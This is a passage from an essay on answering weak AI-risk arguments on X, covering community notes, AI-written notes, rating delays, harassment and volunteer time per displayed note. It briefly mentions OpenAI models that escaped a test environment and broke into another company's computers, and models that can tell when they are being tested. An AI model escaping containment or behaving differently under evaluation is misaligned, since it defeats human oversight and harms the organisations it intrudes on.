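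The study found that 7,040 of the 22,499 AI notes in Needs More Ratings had too few reviewers, which implies that the filter blocked the other two-thirds or so. Miller and colleagues found that 54 percent of all notes with this status in June had fewer than ten ratings. The two figures don't conflict, because they cover different notes and months, but they leave it unclear whether a typical human note is more likely to be held back by too few ratings or by the filter.

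The R Street Institute estimates that if those 7,040 notes had received enough ratings, 6,193 more notes would have been displayed and the AI display rate would have risen to 37.7 percent. The institute calls this estimate conservative, but the estimate assumes that raters would have approved these notes as often as the ones they had already judged. Raters may have skipped many of them because the notes, or the posts they were attached to, were less interesting.

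The figure of 908 ratings per displayed human note is the total number of ratings that human notes received, divided by the number of those notes that were displayed. It includes ratings of notes that never appeared, so it doesn't mean that one note needs 908 ratings. It shows how much of other volunteers' attention the system uses for each note it displays.

Half of the decisions took longer than about six hours, and a tenth took longer than about 45 hours. A typical post gets most of its first day's views within six hours. AI notes didn't reach a decision meaningfully faster after submission, because they wait for the same human raters.

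### How AI note writers work

An AI note writer is a program that reads posts, searches for evidence and submits notes through a connection X provides for software. The first began operating in September 2025. To gain access, a program must submit 50 test notes, of which at least 95 percent must contain working links and at least 98 percent must be free of abuse. A separate AI model must also rate enough of the notes as addressing the post's claim without adding opinion.

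X then limits how many notes the program can submit according to its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of displayed notes minus the number of rejected ones, divided by all the notes that count toward the score. A program can submit 50 notes a day with a hit rate of 10 percent, and 500 with a hit rate of 20 percent. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 had published notes for rating when Miller and colleagues wrote, and 19 were still active.

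X supplies AI writers with posts in four feeds, sorted by how strongly users have signalled that something is wrong. In June, the smallest feed had about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,000. A signal can be a formal request for a note or something informal, such as a reply asking X's Grok model whether a claim is true. AI writers therefore start with posts that people already doubt, while human contributors can write about any post. This probably explains some of the AI writers' higher display rate, but it may not explain all of it. A field study by Li and Bakker, which Miller and colleagues cite, found that AI notes still did better after adjusting for the number of ratings each received.

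The most productive program is X's own Community Writer, which wrote 41 percent of all notes and 52 percent of displayed notes in June 2026. X's staff run it, whereas Indicator had attributed the rise of AI notes to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Its notes go through the same public system and human ratings as everyone else's. Miller and colleagues have published the code for Community Writer, but it is their own system and they have an obvious interest in presenting it favourably.

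The Community Writer discards most of what it considers. One model estimates whether a post is likely to earn a displayed note, versions of Grok draft the text, and further models reject weak drafts. These are its results for the largest feed over four weeks in June:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Appeared in the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed the first model | 116,649 |
| Received a draft note | 76,787 |
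| Received a submitted note | 8,981 |
| Received a displayed note | 946 |

After the Community Writer program submits a note, it checks the note's ratings every minute. It can delete the note after as few as three ratings if the note seems likely to fail, which saves raters' time. In June, the program wrote more than half of the displayed notes, but its notes received only 22 percent of all ratings.

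Across the four feeds, X displayed a note on 7.9 to 10.5 percent of the posts for which the Community Writer had submitted one. The R Street Institute's figure of 18.0 percent covers earlier months, includes other AI writers and counts notes instead of posts. Despite these differences, it probably overestimates the chance that X will display an AI note written now.

People can also write notes with AI. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* describes a feature in which a contributor requests a note, AI drafts it, and other contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions. When the feature launched in February 2026, only top writers could request these notes, and only on posts in English, according to Metro Libre's *X implementa notas colaborativas para que la IA redacte un primer borrador*. Contributors with a Writing Impact score of at least two could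 suggest changes. This score rises when raters find a contributor's notes helpful, so a newcomer would first have to write successful notes alone.

### Correcting what needs no correction

AI writers' most common fault is answering posts that don't need an answer. Raters selected "note not needed" in about half of their "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, or 277,282 ratings in seven months. The R Street Institute gives examples of notes that were accurate but missed the point. One explained where a meme character came from, although the post was only making a joke. Another established that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, although the post was about what people had discussed there.

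An AI writer can only submit notes that call a post misleading, whereas 17.6 percent of human notes say the post is not misleading. It can skip a post, but it has to identify which posts to skip. One developer's first version produced far too many mediocre notes, and it improved after he strengthened its filter for satire and rhetorical questions. AI writers check literal statements well but have trouble with posts that rely on irony or an implied argument, as many posts mocking AI safety do.

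Human writers still cover posts that the programs don't. In June, 30 percent of posts with a displayed note had no AI note, and 42 percent had only AI notes. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports that in 2024, before the programs were introduced, the top 1 percent of authors wrote almost a third of helpful notes. In a typical month that year, 30,000 to 40,000 people contributed at least one note.

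The limits on submissions also affect which subjects AI writers choose. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* reports that the election bot's notes on contested political claims seldom succeeded, which threatened its allowance. The bot began writing about health too, and its notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, reached Helpful status. A volunteer who built a program only for disputes about AI might also have to correct easier posts to keep the program's allowance.

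## What community notes can and cannot do about AI arguments

X never displays most of the notes that people propose. When it displays one, people share the post much less afterwards, but most of the sharing has usually happened by then. Notes can correct a false statement about an AI bill, but they rarely appear on posts with a weak inference or a doubtful forecast.

### What a displayed note achieves

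*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted mix of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the mix gained reposts, likes, replies and views at the same pace as the noted post until the note appeared. They then estimated the note's effect from the gap that opened over the next 48 hours.

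| | Fall in new activity after the note | Fall in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

Total reposts and views fall by less because a note can't affect those that came before it. Suppose a post would have received 1,000 reposts, 750 of them before the note. If the note halves the remaining 250, the post loses 125 reposts, or an eighth of its total. The real figures imply that about a quarter of reposts (11.6 / 46.1) and two-fifths of views (5.5 / 13.5) were still to come when the note appeared.

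A note reduces a post's later views only a little, so most people who would have seen the bad post after that point still see it, but with a correction under it. Noted posts averaged 2.73 million views, and by these figures about a million came in the two days after the note. A few enormous posts probably account for much of that average, and some viewers may not read the note. Even so, a displayed note can reach far more people than the few hundred who might see a volunteer's reply.

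Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post cut later reposts by 49.6 percent, while those that appeared after 47 hours cut them by only 6.2 percent, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no effect. Those older posts also gained more views and replies than expected, perhaps because the note drew attention to them. Posts with few reposts often gained a little activity too, so old or obscure posts are poor targets for notes, as they are for replies.

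Reposts fell more when notes used simple language, and slightly more when notes were two or three sentences long than when they were shorter or longer. Reposts fell less for text-only posts (37.9 percent) than for posts with a single image (50.7 percent), a mild disadvantage for anyone correcting written arguments. These are correlations, and the posts may have differed in other ways.

The notes also shortened chains of reposts. Slaughter and colleagues think this may be because notes have more effect on people far from the author, who are less likely to share the author's beliefs. If so, notes, like other corrections, work better on onlookers than on committed readers.

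### Why an earlier study found no effect

Yuwei Chuai has led several studies of community notes. The earliest, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023), found no evidence that introducing notes reduced engagement with misleading posts. The researchers compared total retweets and likes on posts from before and after the site made notes public, first in the United States in October 2022 and then worldwide that December.

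Community notes may not have caused the drop in retweets seen after their American launch. Posts with a displayed note got 35.5 percent fewer retweets, relative to posts that contributors had called misleading but whose notes never appeared. However, retweets of posts that contributors had defended as not misleading fell by a similar 39.5 percent. Displayed notes couldn't have caused that drop, because the site doesn't display notes that defend a post. The researchers suggested that broader changes on the site had affected both groups.

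This result is compatible with a large fall in reposts after a note appears. The study used each post's total, which includes reposts made before the note, and the average displayed note at that time appeared more than two days after the post. When the researchers compared noted posts with defended ones, they estimated a 17 percent fall in retweets for the American launch, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 41 percent fall to a 17 percent rise. The 11.6 percent fall in total reposts that Slaughter and colleagues later found is well inside that range, so the early study could have missed a real effect of that size.

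Some of the same researchers then collected minute-by-minute repost counts for 237,677 posts. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) reports that displayed notes cut later reposts by 62 percent. This estimate is higher than Slaughter and colleagues' partly because it covers a longer period, during which the effect grew from about 25 percent in the programme's first two public months to about 70 percent by mid-2024. Users also deleted 17.3 percent of their posts that had a displayed note, compared with 9.8 percent of those whose notes never appeared.

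### How long notes take

Published figures for the delay range from less than five hours to nearly three days, mainly because some researchers count from when someone submits the note and others from when the post appears. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) measured it both ways in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. Chuai's 2023 and 2024 studies counted from when the post appeared.

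| Delay until X displays the note | Counted from | Notes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Median 4 hours 47 minutes | Submission of the note | All countries, January to March 2025 |
| Median 15 hours 17 minutes | Publication of the post | All countries, January to March 2025 |
| Median 18.1 hours, mean 61.4 hours | Publication of the post | English, October 2022 to June 2024 |
| Mean 2.85 days, later 2.23 days | Publication of the post | English, after the American and then the worldwide launch |

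The mean of 61.4 hours is more than three times the median for the same notes because some notes appear many days late. The median is a better guide to what a volunteer can expect.

In the 2025 figures, most of the delay seems to come before anyone writes the note. Subtracting one median from the other gives only a rough estimate, but the difference is more than ten hours, about twice as long as the rating takes. A volunteer who finds a bad post early and writes the note at once can therefore shorten the delay considerably.

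Many people see a post before even a quick note appears on it. Posts that receive notes spread for longer than ordinary posts, but in the 2024 study they still got half of their first 36 hours of reposts within 6.25 hours. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that only 13.5 percent of helpful notes appear by the time a post reaches its half-life. They also cite a study of 2.2 million posts in which 99.3 percent of misleading posts received a debunking reply within two hours, while notes took about 24 hours on average. A volunteer who has a good source ready can reply immediately and also propose a note.

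### When raters disagree

The bridging algorithm displays a note only if raters who usually disagree support it, so notes on divisive subjects are the least likely to be displayed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study, published in *Science Advances* in July 2026, covers all 1.9 million notes written up to March 2025. The researchers estimated the politics of X accounts in 13 countries from the legislators those accounts followed. In every country, the algorithm's viewpoint scores matched the main political divide, and raters on both sides of it supported the notes that were displayed.

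The algorithm was therefore working as X intended, and as a result X displayed fewer notes on contested subjects. Around the 2024 American presidential election, X displayed 6.9 percent of notes about the election, compared with 14.7 percent of all notes from the same weeks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found smaller gaps in the same direction in Britain (8.2 and 10.9 percent), France (12.8 and 16.8 percent) and Germany (8.6 and 11.9 percent). X displayed 39 percent of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, which few people in any party defend.

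Posts about the 2026 midterms showed a similar result. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, examined 189 posts that repeated false claims about the elections. Only 13 (6.9 percent) had a note. One post without a note presented a two-hour extension of voting in Dallas County as proof of fraud and received more than 270,000 views in seven months.

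This percentage matches Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figure for the 2024 election by coincidence. They counted proposed notes that X displayed, while NewsGuard counted false posts that carried one. NewsGuard also chose posts that matched its database of debunked claims, so its figure doesn't apply to false posts in general. It also doesn't show how many of the other 176 posts had notes waiting for approval.

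Raters can fail to agree even on a simple fact, as a case from Los Angeles shows. After the mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. In fact, an automated news feed had added some candidates' votes a minute before it added his. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly called the claim false, as had a federal prosecutor in the Trump administration. X displayed none of them. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, but the raters didn't agree, so more raters of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

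AI isn't yet as partisan as a disputed election, so notes about it have a better chance of being displayed. But none of these studies reports a separate display rate for AI. If opposing regulation becomes a sign of party loyalty, accurate notes about AI bills may fail the same way the notes about Pratt's votes did.

### When a claim is hard to check

Some notes fail because raters ignore them. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines that contributors had called misleading between January 2024 and June 2025. They showed the posts without any notes to 382 Americans and asked how hard each claim would be to check. X had displayed a note on 9.3 percent of the posts that people judged easiest to check and 5.0 percent of those they judged hardest.

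Contributors proposed about as many notes on claims that were hard to check as on easy ones, but the leading note on the hardest claims received about 25 fewer ratings than the leading note on the easiest. Most of the shortfall was in favourable ratings, and there was no sign that more people had objected. Notes were least common on claims that were both believable and hard to check, appearing on 4.6 percent of those posts, compared with 10.5 percent for the easiest claims.

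Wack and colleagues plausibly attribute this to raters avoiding effort, but their study can't prove it. Only two people judged each post, and their judgements often differed. Notes on harder claims also linked to slightly fewer sources, so some may have deserved less support. The researchers also used an AI model to check whether harder claims were more often true, and found no clear sign that they were.

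The finding is bad news for notes on AI arguments, because the most persuasive bad arguments are seldom obviously false. A rater can check the wording of a bill in a minute, but judging whether people could shut down a capable AI system requires knowing how companies run their models, how a copy might spread, and whether anyone would notice in time. Many raters will move on to an easier note. Other volunteers can help a note that lacks ratings by reading its source and rating it honestly.

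### What authors do after a note

A note can limit the spread of one post without changing what its author posts next. The 2026 study of corrected users by Chuai and colleagues followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared. It compared them with accounts whose posts had proposed notes that were never displayed, and used an AI model to judge which posts were misleading. It found no detectable change in the number of original posts or the number of misleading ones.

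The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading beforehand responded worst, writing 10.2 percent more original posts after their first correction than expected from the comparison accounts. They may also have written about 8 percent more misleading posts, though the evidence is weaker. The researchers don't know why, but some account holders may have been defending themselves, and others may have been responding to the attention.

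Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which displaying a note on a post increased anger in the replies by 13.2 percent and moral outrage by 16.0 percent. A volunteer who gets a note displayed on an accelerationist's post can expect the accelerationist to keep posting, perhaps in a more heated thread. The note can still help people who see the post later.

### Notes about SB 1047

The argument over SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, produced both false claims and real disagreements. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* distinguishes false claims about what the bill required from the question of whether to regulate AI models or their uses, which it treats as a genuine disagreement.

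Birdwatch Archive (2024) contains several kinds of notes from this dispute. The times in the table come from the ID numbers of the notes and posts, which encode when each was created.

| What the note argued | Written after the post | Ratings listed |
|---|---|---|
| The shutdown duty covered only models "controlled by a developer" | About 4 weeks | 15 |
| The bill covered only models costing more than $100 million | About 8 hours | 13 |
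| Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill | About 3 days | 16 |
| An article covered safety advocates' conflicts of interest but not those of the bill's critics | About 20 hours | 6 |
| The post needed no note, because the bill's liability standards would affect every model-maker | About 2.5 hours | 14 |

X can't have displayed the last of these, because it doesn't show notes that call a post "not misleading". The archive lists ratings of the other four but not the status X gave them, so it is unclear whether the public ever saw them. X was displaying about one note in ten at the time, which gives roughly a two-in-three chance that none of the four appeared.

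The notes on the shutdown duty and the cost threshold were accurate on the points they corrected. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. This threshold was part of the bill's definition of a covered model, so only a new law could have changed it. The analysis also confirms that the shutdown duty covered only models that developers controlled themselves.

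A correct note can still come too late to help. The shutdown note came about four weeks after the post, so it would probably have done almost nothing to limit the post's spread even if X had displayed it. The note about Google, Meta and OpenAI made an equally simple point and linked to a Reuters report, but ten of its 16 ratings listed on Birdwatch Archive came more than a month after it was written.

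The note on the threshold came soon enough to matter, and at least two raters marked it helpful (Birdwatch Archive; Birdwatch Archive). But after stating the threshold, its writer added a sentence about why the governor had vetoed the bill, which gave raters a second, more debatable statement to judge. A note with only the threshold and a link to the bill would have been harder to reject.

The contributor who thought the same post needed no note made a prediction about lawsuits that the $100 million threshold doesn't refute. The threshold determines who had to comply with the bill, not how courts might later treat everyone else. A reader could accept the note and still agree with the post's broader complaint.

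The note about conflicts of interest didn't identify a false statement. Its writer objected that an article had left out critics with financial interests in technology, such as Meta and the investment firm a16z. That may have been a fair criticism, but a rater could agree with it and still think it belonged in a reply rather than a note.

### Why inferences and forecasts rarely get notes

X's categories leave little room for notes about opinions and predictions. The form that contributors fill in, which is preserved with each archived note, lists "personal opinion" as one reason to call a post not misleading. Raters can also mark a note as unhelpful because it contains "opinion or speculation". If a post predicts that AI will never threaten humanity, contributors can call the prediction an opinion that needs no note, and raters can reject as speculation any note that predicts the opposite.

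A weak inference is only slightly easier to correct. Suppose a volunteer wants a note under "We can always just turn it off", and drafts this:

> In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's computers. [link to a report]

The note is accurate and has a source, but it doesn't contradict the post. An informed sceptic would point out that OpenAI may still have been able to switch off the models. To connect the incident with the conclusion, the volunteer would have to explain why someone might notice a future escape too late. That explanation is an argument, and raters who trust off switches have good reason to say it belongs in a reply.

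Forecasts are even harder to correct with a note, because no document can prove them wrong. If a post puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent, a note could at most cite people who give higher figures, which would only show that they disagree.

However, posts about the future often include a claim about the present, which may be checkable. A note can't usefully correct the forecast "AI will never kill everyone", but it can correct "No AI researcher thinks AI could kill everyone", because surveys have asked AI researchers about this and many gave a probability well above zero. X's form also lets note writers call a post misleading because it presents an "unverified claim" as fact. This might cover a post claiming that scientists have proved AI safe, if the study it cites didn't prove that. The note should correct only the statement about researchers or the study, not the forecast.

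Safety advocates face the same rules. A post saying that all experts expect AI to cause human extinction may receive a note because it makes a false claim about experts, but critics will have to answer "I think AI will probably kill us" in the replies because it is a forecast.

### A note-writing bot in the midterms

The person who examined the notes about Pratt later built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterms and described the experience. The bot looks for requests for notes on election posts, searches for evidence, and uses several AI models to draft and check a correction. The operator approves each draft before the bot submits it.

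Finding evidence was harder than the operator had expected. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and election officials sometimes explain an incident only on Facebook or X, where the bot can't always read posts. When it can't, it has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat the explanation elsewhere. A new rumour may also be about something nobody has investigated yet.

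Accurate notes often failed as well. When posts falsely claimed that the Texas politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution, contributors proposed more than 100 notes on the most prominent posts. The bot's note received five ratings, and X was displaying only about 2 percent of the other notes when the operator checked. Raters sometimes dismissed well-established facts as opinion when the facts were inconvenient for their side.

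Raters may have good reason to reject notes that add background, such as research on how rare voter fraud is. When a local case of mail theft turns into a story about a rigged national election, evidence that fraud is rare doesn't show what happened in that town.

Volunteers correcting AI arguments will often want to add context. For example, when a post claims that a model passed a safety test, a volunteer may want to explain that some models can tell when they are being tested. If the model did pass, that explanation probably belongs in a reply. If it failed, a note can give the correct result without the explanation.

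This is one person's experience with one bot, on a topic that divides Americans more than AI does. The bot did better on harmless health questions, which suggests that the topic matters at least as much as the writing.

### The case for requiring agreement

Supporters of the system argue that displayed notes are useful because the requirements for display are hard to meet. Chuai and colleagues' 2024 study cites surveys in which 70 percent of Republicans and half of all American adults said fact-checkers were biased. People who distrust fact-checkers may pay more attention to a note if it needed support from raters on their own side. The R Street Institute similarly describes agreement across perspectives as a signal of quality and neutrality. DiResta supports the system as an addition to professional fact-checking, despite its failure in Los Angeles.

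The evidence on reposts is consistent with this. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes cut later reposts by 55.1 percent on right-leaning posts and 41.8 percent on left-leaning ones. They had expected a smaller effect on right-leaning posts, whose readers are more likely to be conservative. The posts may have differed in other ways, and someone who stops sharing a post may still believe it, but conservatives' distrust of fact-checkers evidently didn't make the notes useless.

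Experiments on trust support the defence less than its advocates might hope. Wack and colleagues describe one in which people trusted an explanatory note more than a plain warning that a post was misleading. The extra trust came mainly from the explanation, not from people trusting ordinary users more than experts. Professional fact-checkers might therefore gain much of the same trust by explaining their reasons beneath the post.

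The agreement rule also keeps bad notes from appearing. In Los Angeles, eight of the 60 notes argued that the false story about Pratt's votes was true, and X didn't display those either. But a draft can still spread before raters approve it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note that wrongly claimed a recent MSNBC video of a large crowd in Boston was from 2017. X never approved the note, but people shared screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

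An easier standard for displaying notes would help accelerationists as much as safety advocates. X might display more of the accurate notes about AI bills, but it might also display notes claiming that researchers have debunked the risk of extinction. Under the present rule, people who disagree about that risk have to argue about it in posts and replies.

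## What an hour of volunteer work buys

Answering bad arguments about AI takes a volunteer's time and can bring abuse and bad moods. A community note also takes up other people's time. These downsides are uncertain, but the benefits are more uncertain, because nobody has measured how much a post on X changes its readers' views about AI risk.

### Why refuting takes longer than asserting

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed that refuting bullshit takes "an order of magnitude" (about ten times) more energy than producing it, a claim now called Brandolini's law. According to *Bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), he had just read a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and then watched Silvio Berlusconi and a journalist attack each other on television.

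The tenfold figure in Brandolini's law comes from a tweet, not a measurement. *Slopaganda* (2025) describes the tweet as facetious, and *Brandolini's Law*, a newsletter essay, treats the law as a general observation that is sometimes wrong. The nearest thing to data comes from the R Street Institute, which wanted to put a price on the work of writing community notes. It found no reliable figures for how long a note takes, so it assumed 20 minutes to two hours. If the misleading post took a minute to write, the note would take 20 to 120 times as long.

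The gap narrows when a volunteer answers the same argument repeatedly. Suppose the first answer to "We can always just turn it off" takes an hour of reading and drafting, and each later answer takes five minutes. Ten answers then take 105 minutes, or about ten minutes each. AI makes it faster to produce both bad arguments and corrections. In the field test described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters across the political spectrum preferred AI-written notes to human ones.

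*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that corrections have to match the scale and speed of false claims, since a correction does nothing for someone who never sees it. This is a good reason not to answer every bad post, but a weaker objection to answering a few that many people have read.

### Harassment

The most alarming figures on harassment come from *Physician and Biomedical Scientist Harassment on Social Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Royan, Pendergrast and colleagues, 2023), a summer 2022 survey of 359 American physicians, biomedical scientists and trainees recruited through Twitter. Sixty-six percent had experienced harassment on social media, and 18 percent said somebody had shared their private information. Harassment was more common among those who posted public health messages (70 percent) than among the 46 who didn't (39 percent). People chose whether to take part,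 and those with a bad experience had more reason to, so these figures are probably too high for scientists in general.

Results from a random sample are less alarming. *Patterns of attacks against scholars in Germany* (Blümel and Brandt, 2026) reports on about 2,600 researchers who answered a survey in late 2023 and early 2024. Fewer than 3 percent had experienced death threats or physical violence. Trolling was much more common, at 23 percent among engineering scholars and 29 percent among humanities scholars. About one in 20 of the people contacted answered, so this survey may also have attracted people who had attacks to report.

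The German survey also found that researchers who communicated more faced a higher risk of threats, and the risk depended heavily on the subject. Ten percent of sociologists reported attacks serious enough to involve the law, compared with 2 percent of the reference group. Neither survey covers unpaid volunteers or arguments about AI. A volunteer who posts a few polite replies a week should probably expect some trolling and a small chance of something worse, and that chance may grow if AI becomes more partisan. Writing under a consistent pseudonym makes it harder for an angry stranger to find the volunteer's home or employer.

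Abuse also takes time that isn't counted in hours spent writing. *Public backlash against science communicators* lists distraction from work, stress and self-censorship among the effects of abuse. But some people became more resilient or more determined to keep communicating.

### Burnout

*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) cites a study in which volunteer moderators' two main reasons for quitting were lack of time and struggles with fellow moderators. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026) reports that moderators on Facebook and Reddit often left because of conflict, burnout and unsupportive leaders, rather than traumatic content. Someone who answers AI arguments alone avoids quarrels with a team, but has nobody to take over when they need a week off.

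Many note writers stop early too. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that 46 percent of the people who contributed in the first half of 2023 were still active a year later, and 29 percent were still active in the first half of 2025. A large group never wrote a second note. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that people whose notes X never displays are less likely to continue. At the average display rate for human writers, 8.9 percent, a new writer has a 36 percent chance that none of their first 11 notes will appear.

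### Does X damage attention and mood?

Critics of the 2024 proposal objected mainly to what X does to its users' thinking. The closest evidence is *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht, 2024). In spring 2021, the researchers sent 252 American users five short surveys a day for a week, which asked whether they had used Twitter in the past half-hour and how they felt.

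When people had just used Twitter, their well-being was 0.10 standard deviations lower than at other times, their outrage was 0.19 higher, and their sense of belonging to an online community was 0.11 higher. For comparison, talking with someone in person was associated with a rise in well-being of 0.15 standard deviations. These are averages, and many participants felt better after using the site.

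The study can't show that Twitter caused the changes, because people who are already bored or angry may be more likely to open it. The later experiment, which added hostile posts to people's X feeds, is better evidence of causation, and the extra anger in that experiment had faded by the final survey.

Replying to other people's posts on Twitter was associated with a stronger sense of belonging and had no detectable link to outrage, while using Twitter to seek information was associated with more outrage. Writing answers may therefore be less unpleasant than searching the feed for something to answer. A volunteer could ask friends to send them posts worth answering instead of browsing the feed.

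The outrage result gives some support to the critics' point about conflict. None of this settles their claim about thinking, because Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues didn't measure attention span or quality of reasoning. To test that claim properly, researchers could pay a random half of a group of regular users to leave X for a month, then compare how well both halves followed a long argument.

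Even a small effect on thinking would matter for some people. If an evening on X made an AI safety researcher 5 percent less productive over the next eight-hour day, they would lose the equivalent of 24 minutes of research. A volunteer whose day job is unrelated to AI safety might lose as much work time, but that time would not have gone to AI safety.

### The hours behind one displayed note

At a display rate of 8.9 percent, people write about 11 notes for each one that X displays (1 / 0.089 = 11.2). If a note takes an hour to write, one displayed note takes about 11 hours.

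Raters spend even more time than writers on each displayed note. Human-written notes take 908 ratings for each one displayed, which adds 22.7 hours at the R Street Institute's assumed 1.5 minutes per rating. The table repeats the calculation for the institute's range of writing times.

| Time to write one note | Writing | Rating by others | Total per displayed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3.7 hours | 22.7 hours | 26.4 hours |
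| 1 hour | 11.2 hours | 22.7 hours | 33.9 hours |
| 2 hours | 22.5 hours | 22.7 hours | 45.2 hours |

The middle estimate of 34 hours is about 2,000 times the minute that someone might spend on a misleading post, far above Brandolini's tenfold figure. Whether the effort is worthwhile also depends on how many people will see the note. A displayed note may be worth 34 hours if the post still has a million views to come, but a note under an obscure post won't be worth even one.

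Notes on politics take more time. Just 5.7 percent of them are displayed, so a writer must write 17 or 18 for each one displayed, which takes about 17.5 hours at an hour per note. A newcomer may also need to submit about 60 ratings before being allowed to write notes, which takes another hour and a half.

A careful volunteer can do better than these averages by choosing recent posts that make a plainly false statement and can be corrected with a source anyone can check in a minute. Counting all the rating hours toward one person's note also overstates the time it adds, because many raters would otherwise have spent those hours rating other people's notes.

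Rating notes may be a better use of a spare hour than writing. AI-written notes need 304 ratings, or 7.6 hours of volunteer time, for each one displayed. A volunteer can give 40 ratings in an hour, about an eighth of the ratings needed for one displayed AI-written note and less than a twentieth of those needed for a human-written one. An extra rating adds little to a note that already has dozens, so the hour is best spent on notes with fewer than ten ratings.

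### Estimating effect per hour

The formula at the beginning counted people who changed their minds, but most experiments report an average shift. For these, a more convenient version is

effect per hour = (people who read × average shift × share that lasts) / hours.

If a post gets 10,000 views, each from a different person, and 30 percent of those people read it, it has 3,000 readers. In AI Impacts' survey, people who read an argument about AI risk raised their p(doom) by 1.3 percentage points on average. If the post had the same average effect, its total effect before any fading would be 3,000 × 1.3 = 3,900 person-points, where one person-point is one person raising their p(doom) by one percentage point.

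About 180 people attended Nate Soares's Harvard talk, and the average estimate rose by about six points, which gives 180 × 6 = 1,080 person-points. The hours in this table are guesses.

| | Post | Talk |
|---|---|---|
| People who read or listen | 3,000 | 180 |
| Average shift | 1.3 points | 6 points |
| Total before fading | 3,900 | 1,080 |
| Hours of work | 2 | 10 |
| Total per hour | 1,950 | 108 |

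Both totals are probably too high. If people see the post 1.25 times on average, as in the earlier reach example, 10,000 views come from 8,000 people and the total falls to 3,120. More importantly, the survey didn't show respondents an author or mocking replies, and its 1.3-point rise may be partly noise.

At Harvard, only 89 people completed both polls. If the others' views didn't change, the total falls to about 530 (89 × 6). The audience was also self-selected.

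The average shift on X matters most, because it is the only number in the calculation that could plausibly be negative. In AI Impacts' small test with visible counterarguments, three times as many people lowered their p(doom) as raised it. If the true shift on X is −0.5 points, the total for the 3,000 readers is −1,500 person-points, and a larger audience makes it worse.

The share of the effect that lasts is the next most important factor, because it may differ between the post and the talk. If 10 percent of the post's effect and 40 percent of the talk's remain after a month, the totals are 390 for the post and 432 for the talk. People might well remember an hour of listening and asking questions better than half a minute of reading, but no study has followed up either kind of audience.

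The post's advantage per hour also depends on getting 10,000 views, which few posts do. An ordinary post with 1,000 views would produce 390 person-points before fading, or 195 per hour. A speaker who gives the same talk again might need only three hours, including travel, which would raise the talk's figure to 360 per hour.

Skill and effort explain only part of the difference in reach between posts. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares posts on X by three people who announced they were leaving an AI company and criticised its approach to safety. Jan Leike's post in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days, and Jacob Coxon's in September 2026 drew more than 100 million. Lichtenberg thinks it isn't obvious that Coxon's argument set the post apart. Opposition to data centres had grown by September,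 and once many people are sharing a post, others copy them. A volunteer can't plan for such timing but can keep a good answer ready for when many people are discussing the subject.

Person-points also measure only how worried people are, not whether their beliefs are accurate or whether they act. If someone already overestimates the risk, raising their estimate makes it less accurate, and a reader who goes from 11 to 12 percent will probably do nothing differently. One person who starts volunteering or writes to a legislator could matter more than all 3,900 points.

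### Writing one article or making a video

An article that answers a common argument properly takes longer to write than a reply, but many people can use it. Suppose it takes ten hours and cuts the time for each later reply from 20 minutes to five. After 40 replies, it has saved as much time as it took to write. One volunteer might need a year to write that many replies, while 20 volunteers could do it in a week. Each reply still has to make sense to readers who don't follow the link to the article.

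The only published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety communication are for video. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, compared YouTube channels and podcasts by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They multiplied the minutes people watched by weights for how influential the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message, and how closely that message matched what they wanted people to hear. They counted creators' unpaid time as a cost.

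Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. Paying to promote a YouTube video buys an estimated 8 unweighted minutes per dollar, and paying people the global average wage to watch buys an estimated 10. Part of the channels' large advantage comes from the weighting. Robert Miles, whose videos explain AI safety, had an estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes at a cost of about $1 million, or 32 per dollar before weighting.

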